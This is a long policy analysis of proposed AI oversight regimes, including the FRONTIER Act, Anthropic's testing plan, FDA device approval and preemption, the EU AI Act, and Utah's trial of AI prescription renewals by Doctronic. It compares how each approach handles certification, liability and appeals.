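In July Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, a bill that would put these powers into law. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, all frontier developers would publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check each year whether they had followed it.

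Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an IVO. The IVO would have continuing access to the company's records and would judge whether its framework, governance and safeguards were good enough. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

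The bill defines "good enough" as a level of protection at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and $20 billion of expected benefits. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. A model with the same risk but only $5 billion of expected benefits fails. The bill therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the benefits go mainly to its users and the danger falls on everyone. The IVO would have to estimate the 1%, and ordinary tests provide very little evidence about events that rare.

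The FRONTIER Act treats IVOs more sensibly than Ohio's bill does. Under Ohio's bill, an IVO could lose its licence because a system it had verified caused harm, even if the IVO had done its job. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. This would give IVOs a reason to document the weaknesses they find.

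An IVO assessment would not protect the developer from lawsuits. The bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk audits and reporting, and is aimed at laws such as Illinois's SB 315. But it would preserve laws that apply generally, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability law.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. For each order, the Secretary would have to state the reasons and the conditions for ending it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

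Anthropic (2026) proposed a different system in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to require technical tests and audits of advanced models, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aeroplanes, and to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. The company's detailed plan would require developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes any of these worse. An outside evaluator would review the developer's assessment and publish its own view.

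The plan sets no pass mark, so it is less like aviation certification than the comparison suggests. It offers lawmakers a choice of enforcement powers, such as letting a government agency fine a developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and could make it go to court first. The evaluator's judgement would then matter a great deal, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

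Anthropic also rejects the central idea of many state bills, that a company should get legal protection in return for compliance. It says that complying with federal rules should not by itself give a company immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. The law would require developers to do the tests, and an injured person could still sue.

The two proposals also treat smaller companies differently. Anthropic's proposal would start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but only for developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model that needed less computing power to train could fall outside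 the law until Congress changed it.

### Clarity, discretion and appeal

| Scheme | What a company can know in advance | Who decides | How it can challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing system | Risks, sample sizes and pass marks | The regulator, using the company's assessment | The standard has no appeal procedure |
| US practice in June 2026 | Almost nothing | Commerce Department | An ordinary lawsuit |
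| FRONTIER Act | A general test of benefits against risk | IVO assesses, Secretary of Commerce issues orders | Quick hearing, then federal court |
| Anthropic's plan | A list of violations | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Fast review by a court |

China's rules specify how many questions a company must ask its model and how many bad answers are allowed, so the company can fix many problems before it files. The rules are less clear about what counts as a bad answer. "Harming the national image" could cover a great deal, and one item on the list of 31 risks is any other content prohibited by law. Each company must write its own rules for recognising these risks, and the regulator may interpret the risks differently, so officials have more discretion than one might expect from the precise percentages.

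In the United States, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a government that intervened case by case without clear rules. Anthropic had no published standard to meet before 12 June, and neither did OpenAI before its launch two weeks later. The advantage of this approach is that the department could respond to a newly discovered weakness at once, whereas a question bank updated every month might miss it for weeks.

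The FRONTIER Act would keep much of that speed, because the Secretary could skip advance notice when a danger was too close. But the Secretary could act only on a present or impending danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary might not have been able to show such a danger in June.

However, the bill might not prevent a similar letter. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter relied partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. The department could argue that this danger is a separate ground for restrictions.

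An appeal may also come too late to help. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, less than half the 45 days a provisional order could last. Even a quick hearing takes time to prepare, and a developer that is losing customers every day may prefer to negotiate. The requirement to state what would end an order could help the developer more than the hearing, because the developer could start fixing the problem immediately.

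## Medical devices, where approval can block lawsuits

Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's plan, a person injured by a model could still sue the developer after a federal review. Some makers of medical devices have more protection. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved a device after its most thorough review, federal law blocks most claims that the device should have been designed or labelled differently. Makers get much less protection for devices that went through a shorter review.

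### Two routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes bandages, Class II includes powered wheelchairs, and Class III includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval. For that approval, the manufacturer submits its studies, a full description of the device and how it works, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA weighs the likely benefits against the risks and approves the device only if it finds a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

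Most other devices that need a review go through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Shapiro explains in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that the two must have the same intended use, and that a device with new technology must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* adds that the manufacturer does not usually have to submit clinical data.

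| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA asks | Is the device reasonably safe and effective? | Is it equivalent to a device already on sale? |
| Average review time, as courts cited it in 1996 | 1,200 hours | 20 hours |
| Devices in 2005 | 32 | 3,148 |
| Claim that the design was unsafe | Usually blocked | Usually allowed |

A device's class and whether it has a predicate largely determine which route its manufacturer must take. Most AI devices so far have gone through 510(k), so their makers can sell them but have little protection from lawsuits.

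### How the Supreme Court linked protection to review

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Congress did not specify in the law whether a lawsuit counts as a state requirement. Even if it does, a court can block the claim only if it finds a federal requirement for that particular device.

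In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a failed pacemaker that had been cleared through 510(k). The Supreme Court let the case proceed because clearance had established that the pacemaker was equivalent to older ones but had not set requirements for its design. The general federal rules on labelling and manufacturing did not block the claims either, because they applied to almost every device.

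In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the FDA's premarket approval of a balloon catheter blocked the claims against Medtronic, its manufacturer. Charles Riegel's doctor had used the catheter to open a badly calcified artery, although the label warned against this, and inflated it to 10 atmospheres when the limit was eight. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The FDA had examined the catheter's safety and required Medtronic to make it almost exactly as approved, so a verdict that it should have been made differently would have added a state requirement to the federal ones.

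The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists strict liability and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling among the claims that approval can block. But a patient can still sue under state law for a breach of the federal requirements. Lawyers call this a parallel claim because the state duty matches the federal one. If Medtronic had made the catheter from a weaker material than the FDA approved, that could have been grounds for such a claim.

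The manufacturer's protection also does not cover a doctor who uses an approved device carelessly. The first version of California's SB 813, by contrast, would have protected the hospital along with the developer.

### Whether approval should block claims

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority in *Riegel*, objected that juries hear little about the people a product has helped, an objection Scherer later made too. The FDA, by contrast, may approve a dangerous device if the alternative is worse. For example, it had approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. If juries in 50 states could each demand a safer design, they might push manufacturers towards devices that help fewer people.

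A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission before it makes a change that affects the safety of an approved device. It would be hard on the manufacturer if a jury could punish it for selling the only version it was allowed to sell. But the manufacturer can ask for permission to make a change, and it has less reason to ask if lawsuits are blocked. In the earlier example, a company with this protection might save nothing in claims by adding the $300,000 safety check.

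Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, doubted that Congress had meant to take away patients' claims. Congress passed the 1976 law after several devices failed, including the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women had used. By mid-1975 the device had been linked to 16 deaths, and by early 1976 patients had filed more than 500 lawsuits. Congress knew about those suits but gave no sign that it wanted to stop such cases, and it created no federal fund for people injured by approved devices. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with this history but thought the words of the law still blocked Riegel's claims.

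Ginsburg also quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who had written in 1997 that even a thorough review may miss a device's problems. Back then, the agency saw lawsuits as a separate layer of protection, but by the time of *Riegel* it had changed its position and supported Medtronic.

Recalls suggest that the earlier view was right about the limits of review. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 in which the FDA thought the device could cause serious harm or death. Devices with premarket approval accounted for 19% of them and devices with 510(k) clearance for 71%. Yet according to Shapiro, only about 2% of the devices that need a review go through premarket approval or a variant of it. The FDA reserves approval for the riskiest devices, so these figures don't show that approval makes devices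 more dangerous. Still, many people rely on approved devices that later turn out to have serious faults.

The FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, as a change to an earlier product, without requiring a clinical trial of the new leads. Medtronic stopped selling them in 2007 because they could break. A federal appeals court later relied on *Riegel* to uphold the dismissal of patients' claims, although Medtronic still agreed to pay $268 million to settle the litigation. The patients lost most of their legal claims even though the FDA had not done the thorough review of the new leads that was supposed to justify blocking those claims.

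The case for blocking lawsuits is reasonably good when a patient challenges a trade-off that the FDA knowingly accepted, but poor when nobody had found the fault when the device was approved. A narrower rule could block only the first kind of lawsuit, but *Riegel* blocks both unless the manufacturer broke a federal requirement. Scherer's proposal for AI would have kept negligence claims in both cases.

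### The attempt to certify companies

Software makers may update a product many times a year, which makes it difficult to review each version. In 2017 the FDA began its Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, to test whether it could examine companies closely and give a shorter review to products from those with a strong record of developing and monitoring software. The FDA would then track how the products performed after they went on sale.

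Only nine companies took part, because federal paperwork rules require special approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes how officials interviewed staff and collected 250 performance measures, including complaints, defects and how often a company had to reverse an update. They learned more from evidence of how a company's processes worked in practice than from its written procedures alone. This lesson is useful for the auditors who will check AI developers' safety frameworks in Illinois.

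The pilot had legal problems from the start. The FDA could not make companies provide information beyond existing legal requirements. It also limited the formal trial to De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Any special rules it set for a participant's device would also have applied to competitors' equivalent devices, even if those companies had not been appraised. Few products were suitable, so the FDA could not test the approach on a broad sample.

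The appraisals were also too general to support decisions about products. The FDA had deliberately not set the criteria in advance so that it could learn which ones mattered. When it tried adding summaries of the appraisals to old applications, the brief ones raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either a simple statement that the company was certified or a detailed report.

In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and said the approach was not practical without new legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* notes that at least one expert had warned early on about the lack of legal authority.

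Even with new powers, the FDA would have had to examine products. It found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that it needed to do more work before relying on an appraisal alone even for low-risk ones.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can now handle frequent updates by approving a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes to a device and the tests they must pass. The company can then make those changes without a new application. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, explains what the agency expects from makers of AI devices.

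1. The company lists a small number of specific changes. It says how often it will make them, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. For each change, it describes how it will collect data, retrain the model and test the result. It sets the pass marks in advance and explains how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests will control the risks.
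4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it accepts both, the company can make a listed change once the new version has passed the planned tests. If the version fails and the company cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the result and leave the change out.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures on adults' X-rays. The authorised version finds 90% of fractures and correctly clears 90% of X-rays without fractures. The company plans to retrain it each year on new X-rays, hoping it will find more fractures. It will test each new version on 1,000 X-rays with fractures and 2,000 without, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. The plan requires 95% confidence that the new version finds more than 90% of fractures and correctly clears more than 88% of X-rays without fractures.

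The first retrained version finds 930 of the 1,000 fractures, or 93%. The margin of error is 1.645 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000), about 1.3 percentage points, so the lower limit is 91.7% and the version passes. It also clears 1,790 of the 2,000 normal X-rays, or 89.5%, with a lower limit of 88.4%, so it passes that test too. If it had cleared only 1,770, the measured rate would have been 88.5%, but the lower limit would have been 87.3%. The company would have had to keep the old version, even though the new one found more fractures.

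In a hospital where one X-ray in ten shows a fracture, the successful update would find 30 more fractures in every 10,000 X-rays and raise 45 more false alarms. That seems a good trade-off, but a version that cleared only 88% of normal X-rays would raise 180 more false alarms, and the company would have to explain in its impact assessment why it was willing to accept that many.

Under the guidance, companies should compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If a company compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, its software could fall from clearing 90% of normal X-rays to 80% after five updates without failing a test.

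| Change to the fracture software | New application? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more adult X-rays, as planned, and pass the tests | No |
| Accept images from a new machine that meets specifications in the plan | No |
| Retrain as planned, but use a different method to establish the correct diagnoses | Probably |
| Lower a pass mark in the plan | Generally yes |
| Look for bone tumours as well | Yes |
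| Read children's X-rays | Yes |
| Give results directly to patients | Yes |

Even an improvement can fall outside the plan. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that warns of a dangerous change in a patient's condition, and discovers that the software can now predict the change before it begins. The company needs a new application before it can advertise this ability, because the planned tests were not designed to measure predictions. A company that departs significantly from its plan risks seizure of its product or a court order to stop selling it.

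If the device has premarket approval, a plan also complicates the protection from lawsuits. The Court in *Riegel* relied on the fact that the FDA had examined the device in almost exactly the form that injured the patient. A patient injured by a retrained model could argue that the FDA had never seen that version. The company would reply that the FDA had approved the tests and pass marks, and these were the federal requirements. That reply is persuasive if the patient objects to a pass mark, but less so if the new version has a fault that the planned tests could not detect. A plan does not deal with unintended drift either, such as a loss of accuracy when a hospital's patients change.

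### Generative AI and the products nobody reviews

A change control plan works best for a model with one task and a clear right answer. Generative AI is a harder fit because a chatbot can discuss almost any subject and may answer the same question differently each time. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), published by an app maker, none of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026 was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. The FDA had cleared a digital treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia in July, but it is not a conversational AI.

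On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI devices. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the requirements would depend on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Software that drafts a note for a doctor to check would rank low on both, while software that orders treatment by itself could rank high on both.

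The FDA would then assess the device's competence in a way loosely based on how doctors qualify. Katten (2026), a law firm, describes two stages, with benchmark tests outside the clinic and then confirmation in clinical use. This would be closer to certifying behaviour than Pre-Cert was, because the FDA would examine the product rather than the company's reputation. But medical exams work partly because a person who answers a few hundred questions well can usually handle related cases. A model that passes the same exam may still fail when a patient describes symptoms in an unusual way, so the clinical stage would need to be a real test.

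Many medical chatbots will run on a general model from another company. The paper raises the possibility that that company could file technical information with the FDA for device makers to rely on. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. The FDA also asks how device makers should monitor the underlying model, which its developer could change without changing the medical product built on it.

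None of this is policy yet. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper, which asks the public 26 questions, is not even draft guidance. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed in October.

Two FDA guidance documents from January 2026 let more software reach users without review. One covers software that advises health professionals. According to Nixon Peabody (2026), the FDA will not enforce its device rules against some products that give a doctor a single recommendation, provided the decision is not urgent and the product meets the guidance's other conditions. The doctor must be able to review the basis for the recommendation. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) notes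 that the FDA still intends to oversee software that replaces a clinician's judgement.

The hospital chatbot in the earlier example would not benefit from this policy, because the chatbot advises patients directly. The fracture software would not benefit either, because the policy does not cover software that analyses medical images.

The other document covers low-risk general wellness products, which need no review if their makers do not claim to diagnose or treat a disease. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, but one that offers much the same conversations to help people relax may not be. The support chatbot in the Ohio example could therefore perhaps operate without any FDA review. Its users may still include people with depression, and a harmful reply would do them the same damage however the chatbot was advertised.

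Lawyers disagree about how much the revisions changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for comments. They also note that neither document mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented them as a way to promote it. Honigman, in *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026), says the revisions add some flexibility but are not wholesale. A pilot may go further; Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes the government as letting medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety to come later.

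The maker of an unreviewed product has no approval that could block a lawsuit, so an injured user can still sue under state law. But the maker can already sell the product, which is what most device makers want from the FDA, so it has little reason to spend years seeking approval just for legal protection.

### Europe's product-safety system

The European Union's AI Act takes its method from the rules for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The company then signs a declaration that the system conforms and puts the CE mark on it.

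Most diagnostic software already needs an assessment by a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority to inspect products and paid by the manufacturer. That assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements. For most other high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, companies will assess their own systems with no outside certifier, but the products will carry the same mark.

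The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. European standards bodies are supposed to supply such details in harmonised standards. If a company follows a standard, regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A company may use another method, but then it must show that the method is good enough.

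Unlike the presumption in Ohio's HB 628, this one helps a company deal with regulators and does not presume that the company is free of liability to an injured person. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, if a company breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. A company that follows the rules gets no matching presumption that its product was safe.

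A substantial modification, such as a change to the system's intended purpose, requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale, the Act exempts changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment. This resembles the American change control plan, but FDA approval of a plan does not count in Europe. Certificates from notified bodies last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for systems on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, but the notified body can renew them after a reassessment.

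Most of this system is not yet in force for AI. The 2026 amendments moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Delays in writing the harmonised standards were a main reason for the postponement. Meanwhile, diagnostic software in Europe still has to meet the existing medical device rules.

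## Professional licences and Utah's trial of AI prescribing

The FDA reviews medical products, but American states license the people who practise medicine. Software that renews a prescription without a doctor has features of both a product and a practitioner. Utah has run a trial of such software since January 2026, under conditions that copy several parts of a doctor's licence, including a period of supervised practice.

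### What a licence consists of

Before practising alone, an American doctor must finish medical school, pass a three-part national exam and work under supervision as a resident. Licensed doctors must keep up their training, and a state board can restrict, suspend or revoke their licences. Some states and many hospitals also require malpractice insurance. Nurse practitioners and pharmacists have licences with a narrower scope.

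In return, the doctor gains permission to practise. Patients can still sue a careless doctor for malpractice, and the licence is no defence.

An exam is weaker evidence of a model's competence than of a doctor's, because a model that knows the right answer may still fail to help a patient who describes symptoms badly.

In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without them. They often left details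 out of what they told the model, and they did not always pick the right suggestion from its answer.

Those models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting relevant information from patients. But an exam question usually supplies every relevant fact, so a higher exam score would not show whether a model has improved at this.

Models have also failed questions that any prescriber would get right. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and the blood pressure drug verapamil, which are dangerous together. That error dates from 2023, and a current model may well catch the interaction, but a regulator that tested only hard questions would not find out whether it does.

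Evidence from supervised work is more useful. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The clinicians had the final say, so the study does not show how the AI would do alone.

### Whether licensing raises quality or prices

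Economists have found more evidence that strict licensing raises prices than that it improves quality. The White House's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) reviewed twelve studies of quality and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that tighter state limits on what nurse practitioners may prescribe raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

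Early midwifery laws had better results. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that requiring American midwives to hold a licence in the early twentieth century cut deaths among mothers by about 7%. Those laws set a minimum standard where there had been none, while many of the other studies compare strict rules with slightly looser ones.

Clinical AI is closer to the midwives' situation because it has no common minimum standard. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly compares the current approach to the state of medicine before it had national benchmarks for training and licensing. The evidence on midwives supports a basic competence test for AI, but not copying every requirement that doctors face, some of which may mostly protect doctors' incomes.

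### What Utah allows Doctronic to do

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company for a limited time, but only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. In October 2025, the office signed its first agreement on prescription renewals with Doctronic, which offers a health chatbot and video visits with human doctors. The state's Division of Professional Licensing also signed the agreement.

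Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list runs from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, and it includes verapamil. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. A renewal works like this:

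1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

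The plan reduces doctors' supervision in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. Doctors then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. But in August, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the second stage as a check on only 10% of cases. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so supervision may turn out lighter than the signed version requires.

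Doctronic must report every month on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

The licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Injured patients keep every legal claim. But the agreement sets no minimum insurance, whereas the Department of Homeland Security sets an amount for each seller under the SAFETY Act. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Whether a badly injured patient could collect may depend on the terms of that policy.

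The patient may also struggle to prove a case. The agreement exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. Doctronic promises to log every decision for review, but a patient might have to sue to see the log. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, wants medical boards to require records that show what the AI relied on, what it recommended and how a doctor responded.

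### The first results

In May, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the others, which a second doctor then reviewed. In total, at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and the second would agree with the AI in roughly two-thirds of those. The AI would pass the other 280 requests to a doctor, who would consider about 87 of these referrals unnecessary. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. If it does, the published results will be from a more cautious system than the one patients use.

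The agreement lists how often the AI and doctors agree as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Utah's second agreement, with the company Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both have fallen short.

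The comparison may be unfair to Doctronic, whose list of drugs is much broader. State officials also told the medical board, in their *Healthcare AI* slides, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors disagree about one renewal in eleven, even a perfect AI could not reach 98% agreement with them. But a company could easily reach 98% if its reviewers approved everything without reading it. The published results used Doctronic's own reviewers, although the state has begun an independent review.

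Counting a renewal as appropriate when either doctor approves it also makes the AI look better. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so any bad renewal that the first approved still counted as appropriate. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a stomach ulcer, either doctor could approve a blood thinner that the patient should not take. The American College of Physicians makes the general point that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. The state could learn more by inserting test cases with known dangers and by checking whether patients later went to hospital.

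Early evidence on safety was good but limited. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. In August the trial was still in its first stage.

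### The dispute with the medical board

Before the trial, Doctronic's own evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI and the doctors gave the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases. The AI does not diagnose patients in this trial. Bressman argues that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

Utah's medical board learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only after the system was live, although Doctronic's plan had promised to share its results with the board. Eleven of the board's 14 members wrote to the state on 20 April, urging it to suspend the trial immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They wrote that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed when they return after six months.

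The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that doctors were still checking every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. The doctors' checks are a good answer for the first stage. But the trial is meant to reach a stage where most renewals go out without a check, and the board's objection applies mainly to that later stage.

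Doctronic's best reply is that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the AI's eight-part questionnaire may be more thorough than what many patients get now. On whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly considers how much information prescribers usually have when they renew a drug. A fair test would compare the AI with ordinary practice, but the published results do not.

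The state has since set up a working group with the board. Perrone reported in July that the state had also removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

The programme has since grown. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, warned of "scope creep" in a commentary on the trial, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In September Utah let the company Nolla use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that a doctor will approve each prescription in advance for only the first 100 patients, fewer than for Doctronic, although a first prescription requires more judgement than a renewal. However, the drugs are less dangerous, and Nolla's AI can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin.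 It does not treat severe acne.

### A defence for chatbots with a safety policy

Utah requires much less of companies that offer mental health chatbots. Under the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025), a company gains an affirmative defence if it writes a safety policy, files it with the state's Division of Consumer Protection and follows it. The bill's summary calls this a rebuttable presumption, which would be a different kind of protection.

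The policy must cover, among other things, how licensed mental health professionals helped develop the chatbot and how the company regularly tests it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The law firm Epstein Becker Green adds that the company must keep records on its underlying models, training data and handling of users' information. The company loses the defence if it was not following its policy at the time of the alleged violation.

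The defence applies to administrative and civil actions alleging a violation. It appears in the state code among the rules for mental health professionals, which suggests that it mainly protects companies accused of practising without a licence, rather than those whose chatbots injured somebody. That makes it narrower than the Illinois shield for catastrophes, but its filing rules also require no outside test.

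### Proposals to license clinical AI

Bressman says Utah has in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing but wants AI to meet a common set of standards before it practises. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI. Cicero's Adam Meier attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. The studies of nurse practitioners make that motive plausible, but doctors' concerns about blood thinners could still be valid even if they have a financial interest.

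Utah is considering a version closer to a doctor's training. The FDA would evaluate how a company had trained its system, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle later misconduct. The officials' slides also list alternatives, such as keeping AI under a doctor's supervision or relying on clinical trials.

A state licence could not settle questions of federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that Utah can waive its own rules but not the FDA's, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and whether an AI may prescribe at all. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it to prescribe. Requiring both approvals makes sense, because the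 FDA is better placed to examine the software and the state to monitor how it treats patients.

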